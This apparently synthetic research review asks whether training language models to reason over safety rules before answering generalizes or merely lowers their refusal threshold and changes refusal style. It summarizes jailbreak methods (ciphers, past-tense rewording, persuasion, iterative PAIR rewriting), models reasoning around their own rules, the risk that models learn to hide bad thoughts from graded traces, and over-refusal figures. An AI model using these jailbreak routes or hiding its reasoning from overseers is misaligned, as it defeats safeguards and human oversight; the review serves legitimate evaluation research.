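# Does Safety Reasoning Before Answering Generalize, or Does It Only Change How Models Refuse?

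## The question and the concepts behind it

Safety reasoning is text in which an AI language model weighs rules, harms and consequences before it answers a request. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had trained its o-series models to reason this way, and other developers and academic groups followed. Models with such training tend to do better on safety tests, but the reason is less clear. A model may have learned to judge requests unlike any in its training, which a developer would want to know before giving it new users or new tools. It may also just refuse more often, or phrase its answers in a way that automated graders reward.

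A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes for itself, often at length, before it answers the user. OpenAI's system card for o1, the safety report published with that model, describes o1 this way. The text the model writes for itself is its *reasoning trace*, also called its chain of thought. *Deliberative safety reasoning* is the part of the trace that weighs rules, harms or consequences, though most of a trace may have nothing to do with safety.

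*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests directly, without first writing a reasoning trace. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues call this the most widely used method and describe it as weak against attacks that differ from the training examples.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) drew about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and sampled four answers to each, or about 36,000 answers per model. To grade that many answers, researchers rely on a *judge*, a model or classifier that labels each answer as safe or unsafe, or as refusal or compliance.

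### One refusal and three explanations

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reproduces a reasoning trace from o1. The user had written a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and added instructions meant to push the model into answering. The user wanted to know how an adult website could take payments that the police cannot track. In the trace, o1 decodes the request, notes that running such a site might be legal, treats the wish to avoid the police as a sign of wrongdoing, reviews the relevant policy and concludes that it must refuse. Its answer to the user is a one-sentence apology and refusal. On full test sets of such requests, o1 did better than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a trace.

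One explanation is better *discrimination*, meaning that o1 tells harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. It decoded the cipher and noticed the detail that distinguishes this request from a webmaster's ordinary question about payments.

The same trace is also consistent with a lower *refusal threshold*, meaning that the model refuses on less suspicion. At one point in the trace, o1 calls the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed", and it then refuses. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would do very well on a test of only harmful requests, even if it judged them no better than before. The cipher alone might have been enough to trigger the refusal. To check, one could give o1 a harmless question in the same cipher, with the same pushy instructions, and see whether it refuses.

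*Surface style* means an answer's tone, apology, length and format, as opposed to the help or harm it contains. OpenAI notes in its caption that the answer follows "hard refusal style guidelines". A judge can easily label a short apology as safe, which would be right here but wrong for an answer that apologizes and then helps anyway. *Guard models*, the classifiers that often serve as judges, can make this error, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) treats refusal cues as a shortcut in them. A judge that reads traces could make a similar mistake about a trace that quotes policy and then doesn't follow it.

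### Two error rates

Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and a model fulfils 30 of the harmful ones and refuses 5 of the harmless ones. Its *harmful compliance rate* (which many papers call the attack success rate) is 30%, and its *over-refusal rate* is 5%. After the model is trained in safety reasoning, its reported harmful compliance rate is 10%.

If over-refusal is still 5% and the judge's labels are right, the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If over-refusal has risen to about 19%, a lower refusal threshold is enough to explain the change, without any improvement in telling the two groups apart. The 19% figure assumes that the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold, and that the scores for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. If the model starts out answering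 30% of harmful requests and refusing 5% of harmless ones, the centers of the curves are about 2.17 standard deviations apart (0.52 + 1.65). Lowering the threshold until the model answers only 10% of harmful requests puts it 0.89 standard deviations above the center of the harmless curve, so the model refuses 19% of harmless requests.

A change in surface style alone can produce the same 10% rate. For example, 20 of the 30 harmful answers might now open with an apology and then give the same help. If the judge counts those 20 as refusals, the reported rate drops to 10% while the true rate stays at 30%.

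A harmful compliance rate alone is therefore weak evidence that safety reasoning generalizes. Recent work mostly accepts this. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models on safety, treats safety and over-refusal as a trade-off and mixes harmless requests into its training data. But the tests of its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, focus on malicious requests and the safety of the reasoning trace, so they don't rule out that training only lowered that model's threshold for refusing.

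### How deliberative alignment works

*Deliberative alignment* is OpenAI's method of teaching a model its *safety specification* and training it to reason over that text before answering. The specification is the set of written rules on what to refuse, allow or handle with care. Most later methods use parts of deliberative alignment or are compared with it.

Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has not been trained on safety data. Such a model will comply with any request, including dangerous ones, according to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety.

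OpenAI then collects prompts and labels each with a safety category, such as erotic content or illicit wrongdoing. For each prompt, it puts the specification for that category into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. The model then writes a trace that refers to the specification, followed by an answer.

The reward model, a judge that also has the specification, scores these examples, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. According to BlueDot, the judge receives both the trace and the answer at this stage.

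Next OpenAI deletes the specification from the surviving examples and fine-tunes the model to produce the trace and the answer from the prompt alone. Since the rules no longer appear in the input, the model has to learn to produce them from memory. The research paper behind the announcement calls this context distillation. Its introduction, which the Chinese blog post *LLMs之o3* reprints in English, describes the larger aim as models that are "right for the right reasons".

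The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers safety prompts, the judge scores the answers against the specification, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. BlueDot reports that in this stage the judge is given only the prompt and the final answer. If the judge also penalized bad thoughts, the model could learn to hide them from its trace and still act on them. Yuan and colleagues describe the same restriction in OpenAI's successor method. The restriction matters for this report's question because nothing in this stage checks the reasoning directly, so a sound trace and a careless one earn the same reward if they lead to the same answer.

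Some newer methods instead reward the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes this and presents evidence that reasoning models separate safe from unsafe better in their answers than in their traces. Rewarding the traces trains the reasoning directly, but it also creates an incentive to write traces that look good to a judge.

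The filtering step seems to matter mainly on cases unlike those used in training. By the rough estimates of williawa, a forum commenter who has run such experiments, 80–90% of traces still mention the relevant rules without filtering. In longer conversations, though, a model trained on single exchanges without filtering brings up the rules in about half of the relevant cases, against 90% with filtering. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt deliberative alignment as a baseline for its own method, dropped the filter because in a pilot every answer sampled with the specification in context already satisfied the judge.

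In an open replication of the procedure, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller "student" models on reasoning traces from stronger "teacher" models. The students learned to reason but still gave unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the student would have written before training, as measured by the divergence between its word-by-word probabilities before and after. The reasoning seems to exist alongside the old behavior and only sometimes control it. The same guard model, Llama-3-Guard-8B, filtered the data, supplied the reward and graded the final tests, so any bias it had toward a certain style would have shaped the training and then inflated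 the score.

OpenAI's own pipeline deliberately trains style, because the specification covers how to refuse as well as when, and every training example teaches both. In an earlier scheme, described in OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a language model checked whether an answer complied and whether it sounded apologetic or judgmental, and these checks fed into a single reward. People don't always like the resulting style. According to OpenAI's o1 system card, red teamers, who probe a model for weaknesses before release, found some o1 refusals terse and sometimes preferred GPT-4o's fuller ones.

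The successor method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, pushes style in another direction. Its reward is

r = h × s,

where s is a safety score and h a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0 and earns nothing. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so with s = 1 and h = 0.1 it earns 0.1, while a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives might earn 0.7 (the numbers are only for illustration). A model can therefore change a great deal in how it refuses while refusing exactly the same requests.

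### Distance from the training cases

Researchers say a method generalizes when it works on a *new distribution*, meaning test cases that differ in kind from the training cases, but how much they differ varies widely.

The nearest kind of generalization is to new wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, a later model trained with deliberative alignment, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. o3 fully answered the request in technical language and refused the blunter one. The printed part of the reasoning trace for the answered request doesn't mention policy, while policy comes up almost immediately in the trace for the refused one. Whether o3 used what it had learned about its rules depended on how the request was phrased.

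A new language or encoding comes next, as with the cipher. A new kind of harm, outside the training categories, is further from training. For example, rules about hate speech and weapons help little with a model that tries to avoid being shut down. Harm that the model must infer, because no single part of the request is objectionable, is further still. Taking actions is the furthest from training, as when a model with only chat training has to decide whether to send an email or run a command.

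This order is approximate. A model that is fluent in a cipher may handle it more easily than an odd paraphrase, and developers seldom publish enough of their training data for outsiders to tell exactly where a test belongs in the order. An attack that is new to a model can also be of an old type. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, observed that o1 was tested on attacks designed for models that do not reason before answering.

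The three explanations lead to different expectations at each distance.

| Test cases | Better discrimination | Lower refusal threshold | Surface style |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Harmful compliance falls and over-refusal stays flat or falls | Harmful compliance falls and over-refusal rises, most of all on harmless requests with alarming words | The judge's score improves, but graders who look only at content find little change |
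| New language or encoding | The gain lasts as long as the model can read the text, and harmless encoded requests get answers | The model refuses encoded requests in general | The gain changes with the judge and with how well it reads the language |
| New kind of harm | The gain shrinks but survives where the reasons behind the rules still apply | Refusals track how alarming a request looks, whether or not it would do harm | Cautious phrasing carries over and the harmful content remains |
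| Harm to be inferred | The model refuses when the pieces add up to harm and answers when they do not | Little gain while every piece looks innocent, or else refusal of harmless look-alikes too | Vague or hedged answers earn credit even where the model missed the harm |
| Action instead of talk | Harmful actions fall and harmless tasks with the same tools still get done | Harmful and harmless tasks both go undone | The model writes a warning and acts anyway |

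The explanations can all be true at once, so a study can at best estimate how much each contributes. Two results from 2026 look quite different from each other when compared with the table.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful goals scattered in fragments through a long text. After safety training with either SafePATH or STAR-1 (a small set of worked examples of safety reasoning), the model refused 100% of harmful requests stated in one place. It refused less reliably when it had to piece the goal together, though more reliably than before training. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and 36.4% with STAR-1. A lower threshold for refusing explains most of this pattern. The model may also have become better at telling harmful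 requests from harmless ones, but refusal rates cannot show this when over-refusal rises so much.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model only on single chat exchanges, then tested it as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones needing the same tools, the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while the score on harmless tasks barely changed, from 76.6 to 76.7. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. These results are close to what we would expect if the model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even in the setting farthest from its training. The training data may be the reason, because it consisted of matched pairs of tasks that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether someone has authorized the action. A model that merely refused more would have failed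 one of the two tasks in many pairs.

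## Training experiments tested on unfamiliar attacks

Researchers usually test whether safety reasoning generalizes by training a model on one set of requests and then testing it on attacks that were not in the training data. Most of these attacks are *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals through role-play, disguise or persuasion. This test can isolate the effect of reasoning only if the comparison model had the same training apart from the reasoning, and the best-known results lack such a comparison.

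### OpenAI's results for o1

When OpenAI announced deliberative alignment in December 2024, it compared o1 with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four models are now well behind the frontier. The main chart plots scores on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that wraps harmful requests in common jailbreak techniques, against scores on XSTest, the set of harmless requests that look harmful. The o1 models achieved better combinations of the two scores than the comparison models.

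The StrongREJECT score in that chart, goodness@0.1, counts only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best against the model on each harmful request. If a model resists 27 of 30 techniques on every request and fails against the other three, its ordinary average is 90% but its goodness@0.1 is zero. In a later safety report on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI used the ordinary average instead, and o1 scored 97%, level with o3 and a point above o4-mini. If each answer counts simply as safe or unsafe, an average of 97% could mean a goodness@0.1 anywhere between 70% and 97%, depending on whether the failures are spread evenly over all requests or concentrated in a few. The later figures therefore can't be compared with the 2024 ones.

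The o1 system card gives exact figures for several other tests. An automated judge checked whether each answer to a harmful request was safe under OpenAI's policy and whether the model complied with each harmless request.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe answers | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from a public ChatGPT corpus: safe answers | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98% |
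| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images: safe answers | 99% | not tested | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | not tested | 96% |

These results reflect a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, not just a lower refusal threshold. On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. On images, it was more permissive. Over-refusal fell from 52% to 4%, while unsafe answers rose from 1% to 4%. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, these image results correspond to an increase in the distance between harmful and harmless requests from about 2.3 to 3.5 standard deviations. However, the comparison model refused about half of all harmless image requests, which left a lot of room for improvement.

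These results don't establish that reasoning caused the improvement. o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than the reasoning trace, because o1 went through large-scale reinforcement learning on difficult problems, which may have made it better at understanding any complicated prompt. According to OpenAI, o1 also "inherits" the company's earlier training in refusing harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't compare deliberation with refusal training. Claude and Gemini are worse controls, because their developers trained them on different policies. The judge applied OpenAI's own policy, which favors a model that has learned the text of that policy, whether or not anyone else would call its answers safer.

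A proper control requires training the same starting model in two ways. The 2024 results for o1 have no such baseline. OpenAI has since used such baselines in a different experiment, on training models to have beneficial traits. It compared the trained model with baselines that had the same starting point and the same amount of reinforcement learning, then tested them on cases increasingly far from the training data.

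OpenAI's paper also reports *ablations*, experiments that leave out one ingredient to see what depends on it, including some on encoded and non-English prompts. Such prompts are a sensible test of generalization because a developer can keep them out of safety training and see whether the model still applies its rules to them. The announcement says that the training generalizes strongly to new distributions, but it gives no figures. According to the paper's introduction, as reprinted in *LLMs之o3*, training on written traces gave the model a strong starting point, and reinforcement learning refined its reasoning. Even a very good score on encoded prompts would leave some doubt about the cause, since o1 could already decode such prompts before any safety training.

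Outside researchers had trouble getting the same benefit from smaller models. *STAIR* (2025) tried to reproduce deliberative alignment on open reasoning models, most built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Before safety training, most failed to refuse even simple harmful requests. The researchers combined 25,000 safety prompts with policies that o1-preview had drafted and people had organized, then had two of the models reason over those policies. They suggest that weak reasoning ability, a lack of harder training data or the missing reinforcement learning stage may have limited the result.

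Reasoning ability alone isn't enough to make a model safe. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that models trained to reason only about mathematics or code can reason their way around their own safety rules, for instance by assuming that whoever sent a harmful request has a legitimate purpose. So if reasoning helped o1, the content of that reasoning must have mattered.

### What refusal-trained models already know

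Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) made a much cleaner comparison in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, which introduced the method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. They first asked whether refusal training fails on unfamiliar attacks because the model doesn't understand that a disguised request is harmful, or because it has that knowledge but fails to use it.

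The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B without prior safety training on harmful instructions paired with refusals and ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote the answers. The smaller dataset had 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary instructions, and the larger had 5,000 and 30,000. They then tested the model on plain harmful requests, which resemble the training data, and on four kinds of jailbreak that do not. Jailbreak Chat is a collection of role-play scripts, Self Cipher presents the conversation as if it were in code, Past Tense turns the request into a question about the past, and Persuasive Attack adds justifications for it.

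The refusal-trained model did well on plain requests but badly on the jailbreaks. The researchers then randomly sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and scored the model by its best one. With 128 answers, harmful compliance on the jailbreaks fell by 60% on average, and to below 10% on Jailbreak Chat and Self Cipher. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had enough knowledge to handle these attacks, but refusal training had failed to make it use that knowledge consistently.

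The sampling result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model that refuses at random 5% of the time, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, will refuse at least once in 64 tries with 96% probability (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). It would look very safe on this measure without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. A judge that sometimes mislabels unsafe answers as safe is also more likely to do so at least once when it grades more answers. The experiment lacks a control that samples equally often on harmless prompts in the same disguises. If the model refused the harmful prompts much more often, that would show it can distinguish the two.

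By *superficial shortcuts*, Wang and colleagues mean that a model can learn to apologize whenever a request looks like the harmful examples in its training, without drawing on what it knows about why such requests are harmful. To make this more precise they borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models trained on one kind of data and used on another:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d(p_train, p_test) + λ

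Here ε_test is the error on the new attacks and ε_train is the error on the familiar ones. The term d measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt are in the model's internal representations, and λ is the error that would remain regardless. Refusal training makes ε_train very small but does little to reduce d, so the bound permits a large error on new attacks.

The researchers plotted the model's internal activity for different prompts. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from helpful instructions, while the jailbreaks were mixed in with the helpful ones. The effect of more data also fits the shortcut explanation. Going from the small to the large dataset cut the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance with plain harmful requests, which it had seen in training, from 7.5% to 3.5%. But compliance rose on two attacks it hadn't seen, from 31.5% to 45.5%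 on Jailbreak Chat and from 50% to 58% on Self Cipher. On Past Tense, compliance fell from 66% to 50%.

For their own method, the researchers had GPT-4o reason step by step about each harmful instruction, following written guidelines to explore several lines of thought, reflect on its progress and score the safety of its steps from 0 to 1. One model checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and Meta's classifier Llama-Guard-3 checked that the answer was a refusal. The researchers then removed the guidelines from the examples and trained a model on what remained, as in deliberative alignment. They trained the comparison model on the same harmful instructions with direct refusals. The table gives harmful compliance rates after training on the large dataset.

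| Attack | 8B, direct refusal | 8B, direct refusal, best of 64 answers | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, direct refusal | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 16.5% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past Tense | 50% | 20% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive Attack | 92% | 32% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

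Training with reasoning cut the smaller model's average rate across the four jailbreaks from about 61% to 16%, and the larger model's from about 69% to 15%. One answer with reasoning was about as safe as the best of 64 answers without it. The starting model and the harmful instructions were the same, so the difference must come from the reasoning data. The o1 results cannot establish this.

But several features of the reasoning data could explain its effect. GPT-4o's traces contain far more information about harm than its one-line refusals, so the model may have learned new facts from them instead of using knowledge it already had. A further experiment suggests that the instruction to refuse also mattered a lot. With guidelines that only encouraged more reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the small dataset still complied with 30% of Jailbreak Chat prompts, compared with 31.5%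 for direct refusal training. Adding reflection and safety scores reduced the rate to 11%. In one printed example, this version gave its own reasoning the lowest possible safety score but still produced the harmful answer.

The final version fixed this by adding a closing step in which the model reviews its scores and bases its decision on them, which lowered the rate to 4.5%. In the example, the lowest score is 0.3 and the model concludes that it should refuse "without hesitation". Tying the answer to the reasoning is a real improvement, but a rule to refuse whenever any step looks somewhat unsafe also lowers the refusal threshold. On Self Cipher, however, reasoning alone cut the rate from 50% to 2.5%, leaving little for the later steps to reduce.

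The study measured helpfulness with coding, mathematics and tool-use tests, on which the reasoning models did slightly better on average than the refusal-trained ones. Those tests contain few harmless requests that look harmful, so they could miss a large rise in over-refusal. Llama-Guard-3 selected the training refusals and also judged the final answers. A stylistic bias in the judge might affect the smaller gaps, but it does not plausibly explain the drop on Self Cipher from 94.5% to zero.

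Models can also learn to resist unfamiliar attacks without reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues compared their reasoning method with LAT and RR, which act on a model's internal representations and add no reasoning. Before training with any of the three methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with only 32% of persuasive attacks. The rate fell to 26% with reasoning, 4% with RR and 2% with LAT. On Past Tense attacks, the rates were 6% with reasoning and 2% with each of the others. The researchers attributed the gap to their guidelines, which covered reasoning patterns but not historical context or users' intentions.

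### Separating reasoning from safety data

If the shortcut explanation is right, ordinary refusals should hardly depend on reasoning. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested this by disabling parts of two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained *probes* (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on each attention head (a small unit that passes information between words). One set of probes classified answers as safe or unsafe, and the other classified answers to reasoning problems as true or false.

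The safety probes were close to 100% accurate in every layer, while the reasoning probes stayed near chance (50%) for the first 11 layers and rose above 60% only later. Hu and colleagues took the 10% of heads in those early layers with the most accurate reasoning probes and set their weights to zero. Reasoning probe accuracy then fell to about chance in the later layers too, while safety probe accuracy stayed close to 100%. They also ran safety and reasoning benchmarks before and after the change, and report that the results support the same conclusion that refusals persist when reasoning breaks down.

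This is good evidence that a model can recognize an openly harmful request without reasoning. It does not support the researchers' further claim that the model has no understanding of harm. The safety task was so easy that even a badly damaged model could pass it, and an experiment on disguised requests would be more informative. Neither model had training in safety reasoning, so the result applies to the refusals that such training is meant to replace.

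Another experiment in the same study is more useful for judging generalization. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on four kinds of data: ordinary examples and safety examples, each with and without reasoning. This separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of safety data. The figures are harmful compliance rates, and an answer counts as a failure if it contains any harmful content.

| Training | Plain requests | Changed writing style | Persuasion | Encoded | Other languages | Average |
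|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 65.1% | 18.7% | 0.7% | 60.5% | 41.3% |
| Ordinary examples | 69.8% | 61.0% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 64.1% | 39.7% |
| Ordinary examples with reasoning | 63.4% | 52.7% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 30.1% | 28.5% |
| Safety examples | 43.9% | 31.9% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 50.3% | 26.0% |
| Safety examples with reasoning | 14.1% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 7.8% | 7.6% |

Compared with ordinary examples, safety data alone lowered the average by about 14 percentage points and reasoning alone by about 11. Together they lowered it by 32, more than the sum of the two. So the reasoning seems to help the model use the safety examples, as one would expect if the model learned reasons that apply beyond the original wording.

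The results for other languages are similar. Safety examples without reasoning reduced harmful compliance only from 64.1% to 50.3%, while adding reasoning reduced it to 7.8%. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. It found that training only in English did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm, but that multilingual training could improve safety without hurting general performance. The drop to 7.8% is therefore impressive, although reasoning on ordinary examples had already halved the rate to 30.1%. Some of that reduction may have come from the model getting worse at producing any useful answer in those languages.

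Safety scores on encoded prompts can mislead. Before any training, Llama-2-7B complied with 78% of plain requests but less than 1% of encoded ones, almost certainly because it couldn't read them. Encoded prompts are an informative test only for models that can decode them, as o1 could.

General ability barely differed between the two safety-trained models (43.8% without reasoning, 44.1% with it). This rules out a loss of general ability as the reason the model became safe, but the scores don't measure how often it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

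Hu and colleagues also found that the trace and the answer can disagree. In about 15% of the failures they examined, either sound reasoning came before an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning came before a safe one. Standard DPO treats the trace and the answer as one text and can't correct one without also pushing on the other. Their alternative scores the two parts separately for harmfulness and gives more weight to the part where the better and worse examples differ most:

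w_reasoning = d_reasoning / (d_reasoning + d_answer)

Here d is the difference in harmfulness between the two examples, calculated separately for the trace and the answer. If the traces are equally sound and only the answers differ, nearly all the training applies to the answer. The researchers report that this method made the model more robust than standard DPO did.

### Students that learn the reasoning and keep the behavior

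Pathmanathan and Huang's student models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, which shows the gap between reasoning and behavior on a larger scale. The experiment combined seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. The training prompts came from STAR-41K, a collection of harmful prompts labeled by category. The tests were StrongREJECT, DAN and WildJailbreak, three jailbreak collections that did not overlap with the training data.

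Larger teachers wrote safer answers to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer, which suggests that students don't simply absorb their teachers' judgment. Teacher size had a more predictable effect on general ability, which suffered when the teacher was small. A 14-billion-parameter student that learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher lost between 48% and 57% of its score on general tests. Students that copy a teacher's reasoning traces evidently learn more than safety rules, and they can pick up a weak teacher's poor reasoning on other tasks.

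The students often gave a safe answer to a prompt they had previously failed, so the researchers looked for a way to pick out the safe answers without a judge. Choosing the answer with the highest model confidence increased harmful compliance, since a student could be quite confident in its unsafe answers. With one common measure of confidence, harmful compliance rose by 46% on DAN, 76% on WildJailbreak and 87% on StrongREJECT.

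Comparing the student with its earlier version worked better. The researchers measured how similar the two versions' internal states were at the last word of each of eight answers, and kept the answer with the least similarity. This reduced harmful compliance by 28% on DAN, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT, averaged over all the pairings. After an added stage of reinforcement learning, this method still reduced compliance by 22%, 35% and 48%, so that stage had not removed the old behavior either. Selecting answers this way also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a test of general knowledge.

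Pathmanathan and Huang take this as evidence that the unsafe behavior comes from the original model. That seems plausible, but there is another possible explanation. Training taught the students to write refusals in a new form, so any refusal would look unlike the original model's output, whatever caused it, while a compliant answer would look similar. Selecting for dissimilarity could then just select refusals. A test on harmless prompts would also help here, because a method that merely prefers refusals would refuse more of those prompts.

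The study also changes how to read the sampling result from Wang and colleagues, who took safe answers among many samples as a sign that refusal training fails to bring out a model's safety knowledge. Student models trained on safety reasoning also produce safe answers across many samples that a single response can miss. Training on reasoning seems to bring the knowledge out more often than training on direct refusals, at least in the matched comparison, but not reliably.

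### Harm that the model has to piece together

In all these experiments, the prompt contains the whole harmful request, even if disguised. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested requests that the model has to infer from fragments. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and split each into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. They scattered the fragments through text from old books, up to 64,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) long, and ended every prompt with the same neutral instruction. In the control condition, the whole request appeared in one place.

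With no added text, 15 leading models avoided fulfilling 100% of openly stated harmful requests, but an average of only 52% to 60% when they had to combine fragments. At 64,000 tokens, they avoided fulfilling 95% of stated requests and 40% to 45% of fragmented ones. At every length, the open model GPT-oss-20b reconstructed all the harmless aims that were split up in the most demanding way, so failing to find or combine the pieces doesn't explain the drop. When the aims were harmful, it avoided fulfilling only 40% at the greatest length. It could evidently work out such an aim without applying its rules to it.

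Safety training with SafePATH or STAR-1 only partly helped a 7-billion-parameter model. The first two columns give the share of harmful aims that the model did not fulfil.

| Model | Stated in one place | Pieced together (average) | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

The two kinds of training look equally good on stated requests but differ by 27 percentage points on inferred ones. Testing only stated requests would have made both look completely successful.

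By a rough calculation, a lower refusal threshold could account for all of the improvement. The calculation counts every aim that the model did not fulfil as a refusal and applies the bell-curve model to the original refusal rates, 34.2% for inferred aims and 1.6% for harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold until over-refusal reached 41.2%, as it did with SafePATH, would raise the refusal of inferred aims to about 93%. SafePATH's actual rate was 82.3%. For STAR-1, the calculation predicts about 92%, and the actual rate was 55%. These predictions are crude because short harmless prompts with alarming words are quite unlike fragments in a long book. But the gains on inferred harm are smaller than added caution alone could have produced, so they give no reason to think that the models learned to judge inferred aims better.

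The judge, a Gemini model, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5, a fully harmful answer, as unsafe. Three other models agreed closely with its labels. This strict rule avoids mistaking a vague answer for a dangerous one, but an answer can also count as safe because the model failed to solve the puzzle. The original 7-billion-parameter model looked safest on the hardest puzzles (47.5% of its answers counted as safe, against 26.3% on the next hardest), probably because it failed to solve them.

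### How far a new attack can test generalization

Holding an attack out of training can show that a method has *not* generalized. If a model refuses nearly all plain harmful requests but accepts 92% of the same kind of request when persuasive reasons are attached, it has learned something narrow, and no further control is needed to show this. Success is harder to interpret, partly because usually only the disguise is held out. Wang and colleagues trained on plainly harmful instructions and tested on disguised ones, so their models had to recognize familiar kinds of harm in a new disguise. That ability is useful because attackers mostly change the disguise, but it is little evidence that the models would recognize a kind of harm absent from their training.

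Wang and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting a request until it succeeds. It worked on 68% of requests against their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and 58% against the larger one. Most of the successful attempts relied on invented roles or scenarios, so the researchers put a guideline about this in front of each prompt, and the rates fell to 14% and 4%. For the refusal-trained models, the same guideline did nothing at the smaller size and lowered the rate from 94% to 84% at the larger. The reasoning models could clearly use a new rule, a valuable form of generalization that direct refusal training hardly produced. But the lower rates don't measure resistance to an unfamiliar attack, because the researchers wrote the guideline after seeing how the attack succeeded.

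Real attackers can also study a model's reasoning traces and write prompts to exploit them. A fixed collection of old attacks, like the one o1 faced in 2024, can't measure how well a model holds up against those prompts.

A held-out attack would be much more informative if researchers also tested harmless requests in the same disguise. For Self Cipher, they could present a cooking question as if it were in code and count how often each model answers. If the reasoning model refuses the harmful request but answers the cooking question, it is responding to the content of the request, whereas if it refuses both, it has learned to refuse the format. Testing only harmful requests can't distinguish these cases, because the compliance rate would be zero in both.

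## Teaching models to reason about consequences and reasons

A rule covers only the cases its writers had in mind. A model that has learned why the rule exists, or that can work out what might go wrong, could in principle handle a request that no rule mentions. Two projects tested this idea, one by training models to list possible harms before answering and the other by training Claude on explanations of why some choices are better than others. Both compared their method with training on safe answers alone, but neither compared it with teaching a model to recall written rules, as deliberative alignment does.

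### Listing harms before answering

In a premortem, planners imagine that a project has failed and ask what went wrong. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, turned this into a procedure for language models. The model first lists specific ways in which its answer could do harm, then explains the likely consequences of each. From these it derives constraints that would prevent the harms, and it answers the request within those constraints. In symbols, the trace is z = (H, A, M), for harms, analysis and mitigation, and the model works in two stages:

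z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

Here x is the request and y is the answer. In the second stage, the model can see the trace as it writes the answer, but it doesn't have to use it.

The researchers illustrate the steps with a request for a strong chemical reaction using kitchen items. Given only a list of possible harms, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still described a mixture that releases toxic gas, along with a warning. When the trace also included an analysis of the consequences, the model suggested harmless demonstrations instead. This is one prompt, but Kim and colleagues report that models often gave dangerous answers when they had only the list.

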